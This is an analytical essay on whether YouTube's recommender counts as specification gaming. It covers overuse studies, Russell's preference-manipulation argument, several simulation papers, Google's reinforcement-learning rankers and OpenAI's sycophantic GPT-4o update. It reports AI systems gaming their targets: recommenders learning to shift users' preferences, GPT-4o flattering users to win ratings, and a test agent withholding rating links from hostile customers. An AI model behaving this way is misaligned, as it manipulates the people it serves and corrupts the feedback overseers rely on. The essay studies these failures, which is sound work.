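Economists have estimated how much of people's viewing goes against their own plans. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less a day, a fall of 39 percent. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps is therefore partly a habit, which weakens when people use them less.

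Another random group could set daily time limits that blocked an app when the time ran out. Without being paid to do so, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have had no reason to do if they always used the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

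The economists combined the two results in a model to estimate the total effect. If a lapse of self-control today also strengthens tomorrow's habit, removing all such lapses would save more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved. They estimated the total at 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use, assuming, among other things, that the limits completely removed self-control problems while they were in place. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), adds that the figure varies widely. Self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than a hundred for 13 percent.

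The participants were not representative of American adults, and the estimate rises when the economists adjust for that. The study also took place early in the pandemic. The 31 percent covers all six apps together, so the figure for YouTube alone may be higher or lower.

People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The viewer in the second row of the table above watches four videos too many but still benefits overall.

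This is strong evidence against the claim that people want every minute they watch. But it concerns how much people watch, not what they watch. If people waste the same share of the time they spend watching football, cookery and conspiracy videos, then watch time overstates the value of all three equally, and a recommender that maximises it would not particularly favour conspiracy videos. To connect overuse with radicalization, a critic would have to show that extreme videos are unusually hard to stop watching.

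### Surveys can mislead too

A defender of watch time can reply that people are no more reliable when they answer surveys. They may describe the person they would like to be, or would like the researcher to see. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, notes that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The lowbrow films could be a lapse, or the watch list could be vanity. Morewedge and colleagues lean towards the first view, and think that designers rely far too much on behaviour. But they say that fully replacing behaviour with stated preferences "is not a solution", because people often can't explain what they like or why.

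The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Khambatta and colleagues changed "actually" to "ideally", the same people gave different answers about the same articles. People may give more respectable answers when the question says "ideally", and the recommender trained on those answers was more likely to suggest personal finance tips than a paternity scandal. Milli and colleagues showed people a tweet with its author's name and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it, so some answers may express loyalty to a political side.

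The researchers simulated a feed of the tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on that side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A feed built from people's stated wishes could therefore shut out opposing views more thoroughly than one built from their clicks, which would trouble people worried about radicalization. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that he had a similar worry about feeds based on people's values.

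The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' study are harder to dismiss as a concern for appearances, because participants gave up money and access to their own apps. But the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and the economists think the effect would have been smaller without this guidance.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use surveys without relying on them entirely. A platform could check how reported satisfaction changes with session length. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but too hard to stop watching. This method needs far fewer answers than a rating for every video. It would also still work if people tended to give answers that flattered themselves, provided they did so equally after long and short sessions.

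### The satisfied convert

In the two-selves model, the problem is that a person's reflective self objects to what the person is doing, but someone the videos have converted may not object.

Tubefilter (2018) describes interviews by the news site RawStory at a flat-earth convention. Many attendees said they had discovered the theory or come to believe it at least partly through videos YouTube had recommended. One man said he hadn't searched for the subject and that the videos "came on autoplay". People's memories of how they came to believe something aren't very reliable, and a convention attracts the keenest believers. But these people had travelled to meet fellow believers, so they evidently didn't regret watching the videos.

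In the model, a convert like this has a high $\bar v$ and a high $q$, and he keeps watching even without an impulsive self. With $\bar v=3$, $q=0.95$ and $p=0$, he watches 20 videos in a session and gains 40, four times the benefit at the starting point in the table. By the model's measure, he counts as a great success for the recommender. The model also keeps people's tastes fixed, so it can't represent the objection that the videos changed him.

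YouTube doesn't want to recommend flat-earth videos, even to viewers who are very satisfied with them. It says watch time, survey answers and its other signals "can be overruled" by its responsibility to its users and society.

If YouTube could measure every viewer's satisfaction perfectly, a recommender that maximised it would stop promoting clickbait and would probably stop keeping people up until three in the morning. But it would still recommend flat-earth videos to people who love them and white nationalist videos to white nationalists.

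Part of the remaining harm falls on other people, such as a committed racist's neighbours. Neither watch time nor valued watchtime accounts for them. If the designers wanted to protect such people, the recommender didn't do what its designers intended, even though it didn't fail the viewer.

The other objection concerns how the viewer came to want such videos. Caleb Cain valued far-right videos while he was watching them and turned against them only later. Platforms often ask people how they feel right after a video or a session. A survey several years later would have recorded Cain's regret, but it would have missed anyone who went through the same change and never changed back.

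A recommender's role in creating a preference isn't enough reason to discount it. Left-wing videos in Cain's recommendations also helped him to leave the far right, so if the influence of recommendations cancels his approval of joining, it should cancel his approval of leaving too. People also acquire many of their best tastes from teachers and friends who set out to change them. A critic therefore needs to point to a flaw in the process, such as deception or a feed that hid every good reply. Feeds seem able to shape political views. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes research on nearly 5,000 users of X, whose opinions appeared to shift in a conservative direction when they turned on the "For You" feed and didn't shift back when they turned it off. Whether a recommender might learn to cause such changes because they increase viewing is a separate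 question.

A viewer can be satisfied with a video that serves him badly. Someone who watches a video about a miracle cure wants to get well, but he may give the video five stars and then skip the treatment that would have worked. He is worse off by his own standards, and even a perfect measure of his satisfaction would not reflect this, because he has the facts wrong. The same is true, with lower stakes, of someone who wants to know the shape of the earth and is satisfied by a video claiming it is flat.

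This argument applies to much of what YouTube calls borderline content, but less well to political extremism. Cain believed factual claims about race and IQ that he later rejected, and a viewer who wanted the truth about them had reason to complain. But extremism also involves wishes about who should live in a country and who should hold power in it, and someone can hold those wishes without being wrong about the facts. If such an extremist enjoyed the videos and never regretted them, watch time was a fairly good measure of what he wanted.

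## Whether the algorithm learned to change its viewers

If the recommender learned to turn a viewer into an extremist because extremists watch more, his satisfaction with its recommendations seems like weaker evidence of success. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms change people in roughly this way. This is the strongest version of the specification-gaming view, because the algorithm would be raising its score by changing the people it is supposed to serve.

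### Russell's argument

One might expect an algorithm that maximises clicks to show people whatever they already like. In a passage that zdgroff quotes from the book, Russell says the solution is instead "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". His argument has five premises:

1. The algorithm learns to do whatever gets the most clicks.
2. What it shows people can change what they want.
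3. It gets more clicks from predictable people, because it can show them items they are likely to click on.
4. People with more extreme political views are more predictable.
5. The algorithm can learn how its choices change people, and so which changes bring more clicks.

Writing about social media in general, Russell argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks learns to make people's political views more extreme, because that makes their clicks easier to predict. YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing watch time in 2012, but the argument still works if predictable people also watch for longer.

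The third premise needs qualifying, since a person who predictably ignores every recommendation produces no clicks. Suppose that one viewer has a 50 percent chance of clicking on any video about politics or sport, while another has a 90 percent chance of clicking on politics and a 10 percent chance of clicking on sport. Choosing between the two topics at random would get a click half the time from either viewer. A recommender with accurate estimates of their tastes would still get a click half the time from the first viewer, but 90 percent of the time from the second, by recommending only politics. Strong tastes therefore lead to more clicks if the recommender can identify them and has enough videos to match.

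A devoted football fan has tastes like that too. The fourth premise must therefore mean that extremists are more profitable than other enthusiasts, or that it is easier to turn people into extremists than into football fans. Nobody seems to have measured either on YouTube. Subscribers accounted for most views of extremist channels in Chen, Nyhan and colleagues' panel. This suggests a loyal audience, but many football and cookery channels may have one too.

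### When it pays to change a viewer

The fifth premise depends on how the algorithm learns. Suppose a viewer would watch a cookery video for 10 minutes today, or a political rant for 6. The cookery video doesn't change his tastes, so he will watch another 10 minutes of cookery tomorrow. The rant has a 50% chance of giving him a taste for rants. If it does, he will watch 20 minutes of them tomorrow; otherwise he will watch 10 minutes of cookery.

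| Today's recommendation | Minutes today | Expected minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery video | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Political rant | 6 | 15 | 21 |

Myopic optimisation chooses each recommendation for its immediate payoff, so it picks the cookery video. Reinforcement learning can also take into account what happens afterwards. A learner that maximises the two-day total picks the rant, even though the viewer likes it less, because the rant may change what he wants (a preference shift).

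Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The rant then wins only if

$$6+15\gamma > 10+10\gamma$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be above 0.8. At $\gamma=0$ the learner is fully myopic.

An even chance of converting someone with one video is unrealistically high. If the chance were one in a hundred, the rant would add an average of 0.1 minutes of viewing a day, and the recommender would need 40 days to recover the 4 minutes it lost by showing it. For a system that counts only the next few hours of viewing, recommending the rant would never be worthwhile. A system with a longer horizon would also have to detect the gain of 0.1 minutes a day among all the other changes in how much people watch.

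But if the rant would hold the viewer for 12 minutes today, even a myopic recommender would show it to him. The rant might change him just as much, but only as a by-product. This is the main alternative to Russell's explanation.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define terms for these differences in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would tend to acquire the behaviour given enough capacity and training. In the table, the incentive to change the viewer is present however the recommender learns, but myopic training hides it.

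### Myopic training can fail to hide the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested how well myopia hides such incentives. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. Always cooperating would average 0 points a round and always defecting would average −0.5, but a properly myopic program should still defect.

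Simple myopic learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but when the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate. This happened partly because selection could favour copies whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their rewards.

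YouTube has something like this outer process. For years its engineers used live experiments, some lasting months, to pick changes that raised watch time. An experiment that long could favour a change that raises watch time by altering viewers' tastes, even if the ranking network itself is myopic and nobody on the team has thought of the possibility. The analogy is loose, though, because population-based training repeatedly copies whole networks, which Krueger and colleagues say gives it more control than most such methods. Engineers choosing among a few designs have much less control.

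The team also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which type of article each user would click on. They wrote two effects into the simulation. Seeing an article on a topic always increased that type of user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically ended up with only one type of user. The extra change appeared only once the recommender was more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weak systems don't learn to exploit the incentive.

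### Simulated users who can be polarised

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) came closer to Russell's political example. Its recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. It learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. Crucially, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them keener on their own side. They based this assumption on research into social media users, which they greatly simplified.

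The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it first recommended centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. Then it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the second half of the session, it recommended left-wing articles to the user, who was now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it left centrists alone because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

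The strategy makes sense in terms of clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article, so 30 of them would bring about 12 clicks. The researchers capped that chance at 75 percent. If ten right-wing articles pushed the user to the cap, the recommender would get about one click from those ten and 15 from the other 20. (The ten are an illustration, as the recommender didn't follow a fixed schedule.)

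This is good evidence that a reinforcement learner can find such a strategy without anyone suggesting it. But the incentive to use it was weak even here. A crude recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. The strategy is also unlike the rabbit hole that YouTube's critics describe, in which viewers get more and more extreme videos from their own side. Haroon and colleagues' audit of YouTube found no sign of a phase in which viewers were shown opposing videos.

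Krakovna and colleagues treat changing users' preferences as reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because the user's responses change but the rule for awarding reward doesn't. A click is worth one point both before and after the user's preferences change. The distinction matters in practice because, they argue, most of the proposed remedies for reward tampering don't work here. One remedy that might work is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user originally wanted, but the recommender would then serve people badly when their interests changed for reasons of their own.

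### Measuring the shift

In *Human Compatible*, Russell presents the effect as already happening. Three years later he co-wrote a more cautious paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which states that the degree to which recommenders cause undesirable shifts in practice "has yet to be measured".

They proposed a way to predict such shifts before a company releases a new recommender. A neural network learns from records of what people saw and chose, then simulates how their preferences would develop under a different system. The team tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they already liked. The team also made users with certain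 preferences choose less randomly, which made them more profitable. In effect, this built Russell's third premise into the simulation, and the team acknowledges choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences.

They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

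| Score by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but what it led users to choose was worth roughly nothing by their original standards. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Penalising the long-horizon system for moving users away from the other two sets of preferences largely solved the problem, but engagement fell below even the myopic level, so a company that measured only engagement would have chosen the unpenalised long-horizon version, which changed users most.

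All three simulations depend on the researchers' own rules for how people change. They show that Russell's mechanism can work if viewers can be changed in the right way and the algorithm learns over a long enough period. Whether it worked on YouTube depends on the site's viewers and the software the site ran.

### What YouTube ran

YouTube's ranking system seems to have been myopic during the years when critics say the site radicalized people. The 2016 formula scored each video by the watch time expected from a single showing. In mid-2019, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, by Ie, Jain and colleagues at Google and YouTube, still described the existing system's policy as "myopic" because it scored videos by the immediate engagement it expected from them. One of those colleagues, Paul Covington, had also co-written the 2016 paper.

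However, in a 2012 post to video makers, YouTube said that its suggestions would take account of "successive views" as well as the next one. Some part of the early system may therefore have given a video credit for what people watched afterwards. But the post was about time on the site, which suggests that any such credit covered a single visit rather than the months over which someone's politics might change.

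In December 2018, nine months after Tufekci's article, Google described a reinforcement learning system in use on YouTube. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) adapted REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Their system was one of many candidate generators, so a separate network ranked the videos it chose. A recommendation received no reward if the viewer didn't click on it. Otherwise, the reward depended on what the viewer did, and the system added up these rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

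That is long enough to learn that the first episode of a series leads to the second, but far too short to learn that a self-help video leads to a taste for far-right videos two years later, as in Caleb Cain's story. A gradual conversion could still happen under such a system, but only if each step was rewarded within hours.

The system also learned from records of what people did under earlier recommenders. A new recommender would make different choices later in the sequence, but the engineers left out most of the correction for this because it made learning too unstable. The system could therefore learn what usually followed a certain video, but it would have had trouble finding a plan that works only if several unusual recommendations come in the right order, like the three-stage strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

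The largest gain in the paper, a 0.85 percent rise in viewing time, came from adjusting the training to account for YouTube showing people several videos at once. Another change, which corrected for older recommenders promoting the same videos repeatedly, raised the number of videos watched by 0.53 percent but had no significant effect on viewing time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't be added together, because each new version became the baseline for the next. More importantly for Russell's argument, both sides of every experiment used the same reward, so the gains don't show what YouTube got from looking further ahead.

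### Looking further ahead

The experiment by Ie and colleagues does address that question. For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users got home pages from a system called SlateQ. It had the same network structure and the same information about viewers as the existing ranker, but instead of scoring videos by immediate engagement, it scored them by the total engagement they were likely to lead to over several days, giving less weight to later engagement. The SlateQ group's sessions had consistently and significantly more engagement time.

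So planning ahead did improve results on YouTube, as the fifth premise requires. But it could have done so for many reasons, since a longer horizon can make a recommender better for viewers as well as more manipulative. The system may have introduced people to channels they went on to enjoy, or avoided videos that put them off coming back. In the team's earlier simulation, recommenders that planned ahead got 4 to 5 percent more engagement than random recommendations, compared with about 2 percent for one that didn't plan ahead, and they also recommended items of higher average quality. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos had likewise taken some weeks to show a benefit.

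Google's later work has moved from engagement towards satisfaction. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues looked for early signs that someone would return to a platform, and reported that using these signs as rewards improved users' long-term experience in live experiments. Return visits are hard to optimise for directly because, as the abstract explains, they are only weakly linked to any single recommendation. The link between a single recommendation and someone's political outlook is presumably weaker still, so it would be harder for a recommender to learn.

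*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learner with a more central role. It combines predictions about each video into the final ranking. YouTube launched it first on the watch page and later on the home page and in Shorts. Its main reward is viewers' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time. The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the previous system, and a better model of how people scan a list of videos added 0.66 percent.

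This network estimates how much future viewer satisfaction YouTube will gain if a viewer clicks on a certain video instead of leaving the page. If some kind of video reliably turned people into more satisfied viewers of similar videos, the estimate could include that effect, whether or not anyone at YouTube intended it. But the network is small, with roughly ten thousand adjustable numbers, and it trains on only the past few days of viewing, so it might learn that a certain topic tends to bring people back this week but is very unlikely to learn a plan for changing someone's politics over a year.

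Researchers are still extending these methods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Google's REINFORCE system to optimise for rewards over a whole session. YouTube's current interest in whether people return is a sensible response to the flaws of watch time, but it also makes the incentive Russell described more likely to matter, because a converted viewer returns and is satisfied.

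None of the live experiments in the Google papers tested whether viewers' preferences had shifted. The engineers measured viewing, engagement and satisfaction, all of which can rise either because the recommendations fit viewers' existing preferences better or because those preferences have moved toward what is recommended.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

In April 2021 zdgroff asked the forum for evidence that recommenders were changing people's preferences. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he expected any benefit to be tiny compared with random variation and with the clicks a system could get by showing people what they already liked.

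He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new channel may watch a lot of it, so a recommender that accounts for future viewing has an incentive to introduce her to it, but she may have liked that kind of content all along. Ozzie Gooen, another participant, thought there was little difference between the two, because news organisations seem to shift people's politics by what they tell them, and an algorithm that directs people to such sources could do the same.

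zdgroff replied that news changes people through long exposure. To achieve that, a recommender would have to get someone to watch many videos, and the immediate clicks on all those videos would matter far more to its score than any later change in the person. This is a strong objection. If people already click on the videos that would change them, the recommender has no need to learn that the videos change them.

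It supports reallyeli's rival explanation, that extreme videos get clicks now and any change in viewers is a side effect. He complained that no one had seen evidence favouring Russell's explanation over this one. Another commenter, nora, thought Russell's was likely if people's preferences are malleable and algorithms are strong enough to detect this, and she guessed that both are true. The simulations support her reasoning, but YouTube's published systems give little reason to think its algorithms were strong enough before 2019.

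Part of the exchange was about whether an algorithm can radicalize people "intentionally". SamClarke doubted that current systems have goals, and said that what matters is whether changing people is a good strategy for scoring well in training. reallyeli then suggested a better question than the one about intentions, namely whether the best explanation of why training produced this particular recommender includes its effect on people's preferences.

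### How to tell the two explanations apart

zdgroff suggested letting one group use a recommender while another group didn't, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. That would test whether recommendations change people. As reallyeli pointed out, it wouldn't show why the algorithm made those recommendations. He proposed giving the algorithm a choice between an item that many people would click on and a less popular one that polarises those who do click.

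Kasirzadeh and Evans have a definition that turns this idea into a workable test. A recommender exploits its influence on users if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where its recommendations had no effect on their preferences. YouTube could approximate that comparison by training three recommenders on the same data:

1. The first gets credit only for the viewing that immediately follows each recommendation.
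2. The second gets credit for the viewer's next eight weeks of viewing.
3. The third also gets credit for eight weeks, but the later viewing comes from a similar person who received a different recommendation. It therefore can't profit from any effect that its own recommendation has on later viewing.

The engineers would then count how often each one recommends extreme videos to people who have never watched any. The two explanations predict different results, shown here with invented numbers per 1,000 recommendations:

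| Recommender | Extreme videos simply win viewing now | Russell is right |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate credit | 20 | 20 |
| Eight weeks' credit | 20 | 35 |
| Eight weeks' credit from another person | 20 | 20 |

The extra 15 should mostly be videos that lose viewing time at first, like the rant in the earlier example. Even then, viewers might have discovered a channel they always would have liked. To check, the engineers could show the same page of unfamiliar, accurately labeled channels to people who had received the extra videos and to similar people who hadn't. If the first group chose more extreme videos than the second, their tastes had probably changed.

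YouTube may be able to study how recommendations change viewers without feeding people extremist videos as an experiment, which would be wrong. The ranking system that Wu and colleagues describe occasionally moves a random candidate video to the top of the list to learn from the result. Some of those candidates will have been political videos, so YouTube could look up what the people who saw them watched over the following weeks. YouTube already did part of the training comparison in 2019, when it tested SlateQ against the myopic ranker. The paper on that trial reports how engagement changed but not whether the two systems recommended different kinds of video.

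### How well the claim describes YouTube

Russell's claim has very little support as a description of YouTube up to 2018. The ranker that Google's engineers described gave a video no credit for changing the person who watched it. Nobody has shown that extremists were more predictable than other keen viewers. In later experiments, half an hour of slanted recommendations barely changed most people's opinions. Live experiments could have led YouTube to keep changes to the ranker that worked by shifting viewers' tastes, but no published result shows that this happened.

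The claim that the algorithm learned to change its viewers fits the later systems better, since they learned from what viewers did in the hours or days after a recommendation. By then, however, YouTube was demoting borderline videos and basing the newer rewards on satisfaction. Those systems had some incentive to change viewers, but there is no evidence that they acted on it or that the incentive favoured political extremism.

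Under the rival explanation, the recommender is myopic and only has to learn that certain people will watch extreme videos today. It might still change those people, as a myopic recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, and it could still be gaming its specification if its designers wanted something better than watch time. But it could not learn that viewers watch more after they have been converted.

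## What the case can show about misaligned optimizers

Besides making Russell's claim, writers on AI safety use the YouTube case to argue that companies give AI systems the wrong targets, that nobody notices until the harm has spread, and that more capable systems will do more harm. Some of these claims could be true of YouTube even if the recommender never learned to change its viewers.

### How writers use the case

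*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses YouTube and Facebook under the heading "Proxy gaming has already been observed with AIs". It says that time spent on a site seems like a sign of value, but that systems maximising it often select enraging and addictive content, and that some people develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs as a result. The paper cites sources for the claim about content but none for the claim about beliefs. It adds that these outcomes "are not what most people want from social media". That is probably true, but under DeepMind's definition, whether they count as specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted.

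*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, uses recommenders as its main example of specification gaming. It describes the algorithms as succeeding at raising engagement while "radicalizing users". It then warns that specification gaming becomes catastrophic when optimisation reaches superhuman levels, and gives the hypothetical example of an AI that maximises human happiness by flooding people's brains with dopamine.

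In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that recommenders learn to manipulate people into becoming more predictable. He said that theory and simulations "suggest" this, appealed to common sense for the idea that people with extreme views are more predictable, and complained that the companies' secrecy kept researchers from testing it at scale.

Teachers also still use the case. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) presents YouTube to students who had assumed that software that merely suggests things could only do good. It makes the milder claim that the videos that keep people watching longest are sometimes unpleasant, and that people watch them out of morbid curiosity.

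The AI Incident Database also lists Caleb Cain's story, as incident 263, *YouTube Recommendations Implicated in Political Radicalization of User*. The entry records an allegation rather than a finding, and it rests on a single report, Kevin Roose's article in The New York Times. Its description mentions neo-Nazism and white supremacy, which goes further than Cain's own account of his beliefs. Software labeled the entry "unintentional", but that label describes how a report presents the harm, so it isn't independent evidence of what YouTube intended. The same software filed the entry under malicious actors and misuse, although the database has a separate category for failures of AI systems.

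Roose's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also cites some evidence beyond Cain. Bellingcat, an investigative news site, analysed messages from far-right chat rooms and found that members named YouTube as the cause of their conversion more often than anything else. But people can also reach a YouTube video through a friend's link, so this is evidence about the site and its videos more than about the recommender.

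### Five claims and four readings

Between them, these writers use the case to support five claims:

- Measurable targets drift away from what designers want.
- Companies find such failures late and repair them piecemeal.
- Optimizers learn to manipulate people.
- Firms deploy systems that harm others.
- Stronger optimizers will do worse.

How far the extreme videos support each claim depends on which position about YouTube is right.

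| Claim | Watch time was a failed proxy | Viewers got what they chose | The company got what it wanted | The effect was negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets drift | Strong support | None, if the designers wanted only to match people with videos | None, since the target matched the aim | None |
| Late, piecemeal repair | Strong support | None, since there was no failure to find | Weak support, since the company changed its policy instead of fixing a fault | None |
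| Optimizers manipulate | None, unless the recommender learned to profit from changing viewers | Slight evidence against | None, unless the recommender learned to profit from changing viewers | Slight evidence against |
| Firms harm others | Some support, through carelessness | Support only if satisfied viewers harmed other people | Strong support | None |
| Stronger optimizers do worse | Weak support | None, since a stronger one might serve viewers better | Support only for greater harm to outsiders | None |

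The claim about targets has some support whatever the truth about extreme videos, because clickbait is a clearer case of a measure that failed.

The same recommendations can't be full evidence both that targets drift from what firms want and that firms put growth ahead of other people's safety. If YouTube's executives wanted the extra viewing even when it came from extreme videos, the target matched their aim. If they didn't, they were careless, which is a less serious charge than putting growth ahead of safety. But a writer can use different parts of the case for each claim. Any harm from heavy viewing, which the executives clearly wanted, is evidence about what firms will do to grow, and so is YouTube's delay in acting on the criticism of 2018. The extreme videos of the years before 2016 are better evidence about drifting targets.

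The difference affects what would have helped. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient about AI companies, discusses "intent alignment", the aim of making an AI try to do what some person wants. It points out that this can do harm if the person has bad intentions, and that people often disagree about what they want. If watch time was a failed proxy, better intent alignment methods might have prevented the harm. If the company got what it wanted, those methods would only have helped it get more, and the remedy would have had to come from courts, regulators or advertisers.

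Rudner and Toner use YouTube to illustrate failures that don't appear in testing and become visible only over a long time or at a large scale. The seven years between YouTube's switch to watch time and its demotion of borderline videos fit that description. But Guillaume Chaslot, whose job on the recommender in 2010 and 2011 was to increase viewing time, calls the consequences "unintended—but not unpredictable" in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*. If he is right, YouTube could have found the problem earlier by looking for it, and the delay would be as much evidence of the company's priorities as of how hard it is to spot a bad target.

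### An example picked for its vividness

Even if YouTube is a genuine case, it can't show how common such cases are. Writers chose it because it is memorable, and anyone who collects failures, as Krakovna does for her list, will end up with a list of failures. Suppose that companies have deployed 1,000 systems with measurable targets, and that each has an independent chance $r$ of failing vividly enough to interest a textbook writer. The probability that at least one of them does so is

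$$1-(1-r)^{1000}$$

If $r$ is 1 percent, the chance that the writer finds an example is more than 99.99 percent, and if $r$ is 50 percent, it is even higher. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence about which figure is right, though one genuine example does refute the view that such failures never happen.

The most vivid examples also tend to be the least certain. The evidence is strongest for dull failures, such as misleading thumbnails and tabloid videos. People remember the young man who moved to the far right, but nobody has shown that a different ranking objective would have stopped him.

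There is also a risk of circular reasoning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that "what we intended was helping users discover valuable, relevant content", but it is unclear who "we" are. The people who set YouTube's objective had also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. The Gradient likewise asks who "we" are, and what "we" are trying to achieve, when companies build language models. Readers may attribute a benevolent aim to YouTube because they already believe that AI systems miss their designers' aims, or greed because they already believe that companies care only about money. Either way, the case will seem to confirm what they assumed, and they will have learned little from it.

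Cases in which the designers themselves said that they hadn't wanted the result avoid much of this problem.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, "in ways that were not intended".

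OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores their answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight $w$, training favours the flattering answer when

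$$6+9w > 8+5w$$

which means that $w$ must be above 0.5. Nobody at the company has to want flattery. It is enough to give more weight to a measure that flattery happens to improve.

Before launching the update, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its metrics over these testers. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

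This case is better evidence than YouTube that targets drift, because the intended outcome is much less in doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also withdrew a version that had done well on the company's own measures. It could have defended that version much as people defend YouTube, by saying that users had tried the model and liked it. OpenAI rejected that defence, writing that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

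OpenAI reversed every change at once when it restored the old version, so we can't tell from the reversal how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. One could also doubt that the result was unintended, since OpenAI benefits commercially from a chatbot people like and called the result unintended only after the public had complained. This doubt is less convincing because OpenAI withdrew the new version within days, whereas YouTube took about ten months after Tufekci's article to announce that it would demote borderline videos.

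The same speed makes GPT-4o weaker evidence that failures are discovered late. But the case does show that a failure can get past both automated tests and user trials. OpenAI responded with a typical piecemeal repair, promising to add tests for the problem it had missed.

GPT-4o also comes somewhat closer than YouTube to showing that optimizers manipulate people. A recommender chooses among existing videos, while a chatbot can learn to write whatever wins a user's approval. Flattery is a mild form of manipulation because it works on people's feelings to get a better rating. But OpenAI's account gives no evidence that the model had learned to change people so that they would rate it higher later, as Russell's mechanism would require.

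A system can game human ratings without changing the people who give them. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a language model acted as a customer service agent and had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. Another language model played the customers, some friendly and some hostile. The researchers counted it as gaming if the agent left out the link more often with hostile customers, which would raise its average rating by changing which customers could rate it.

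### Coding agents that pass the tests

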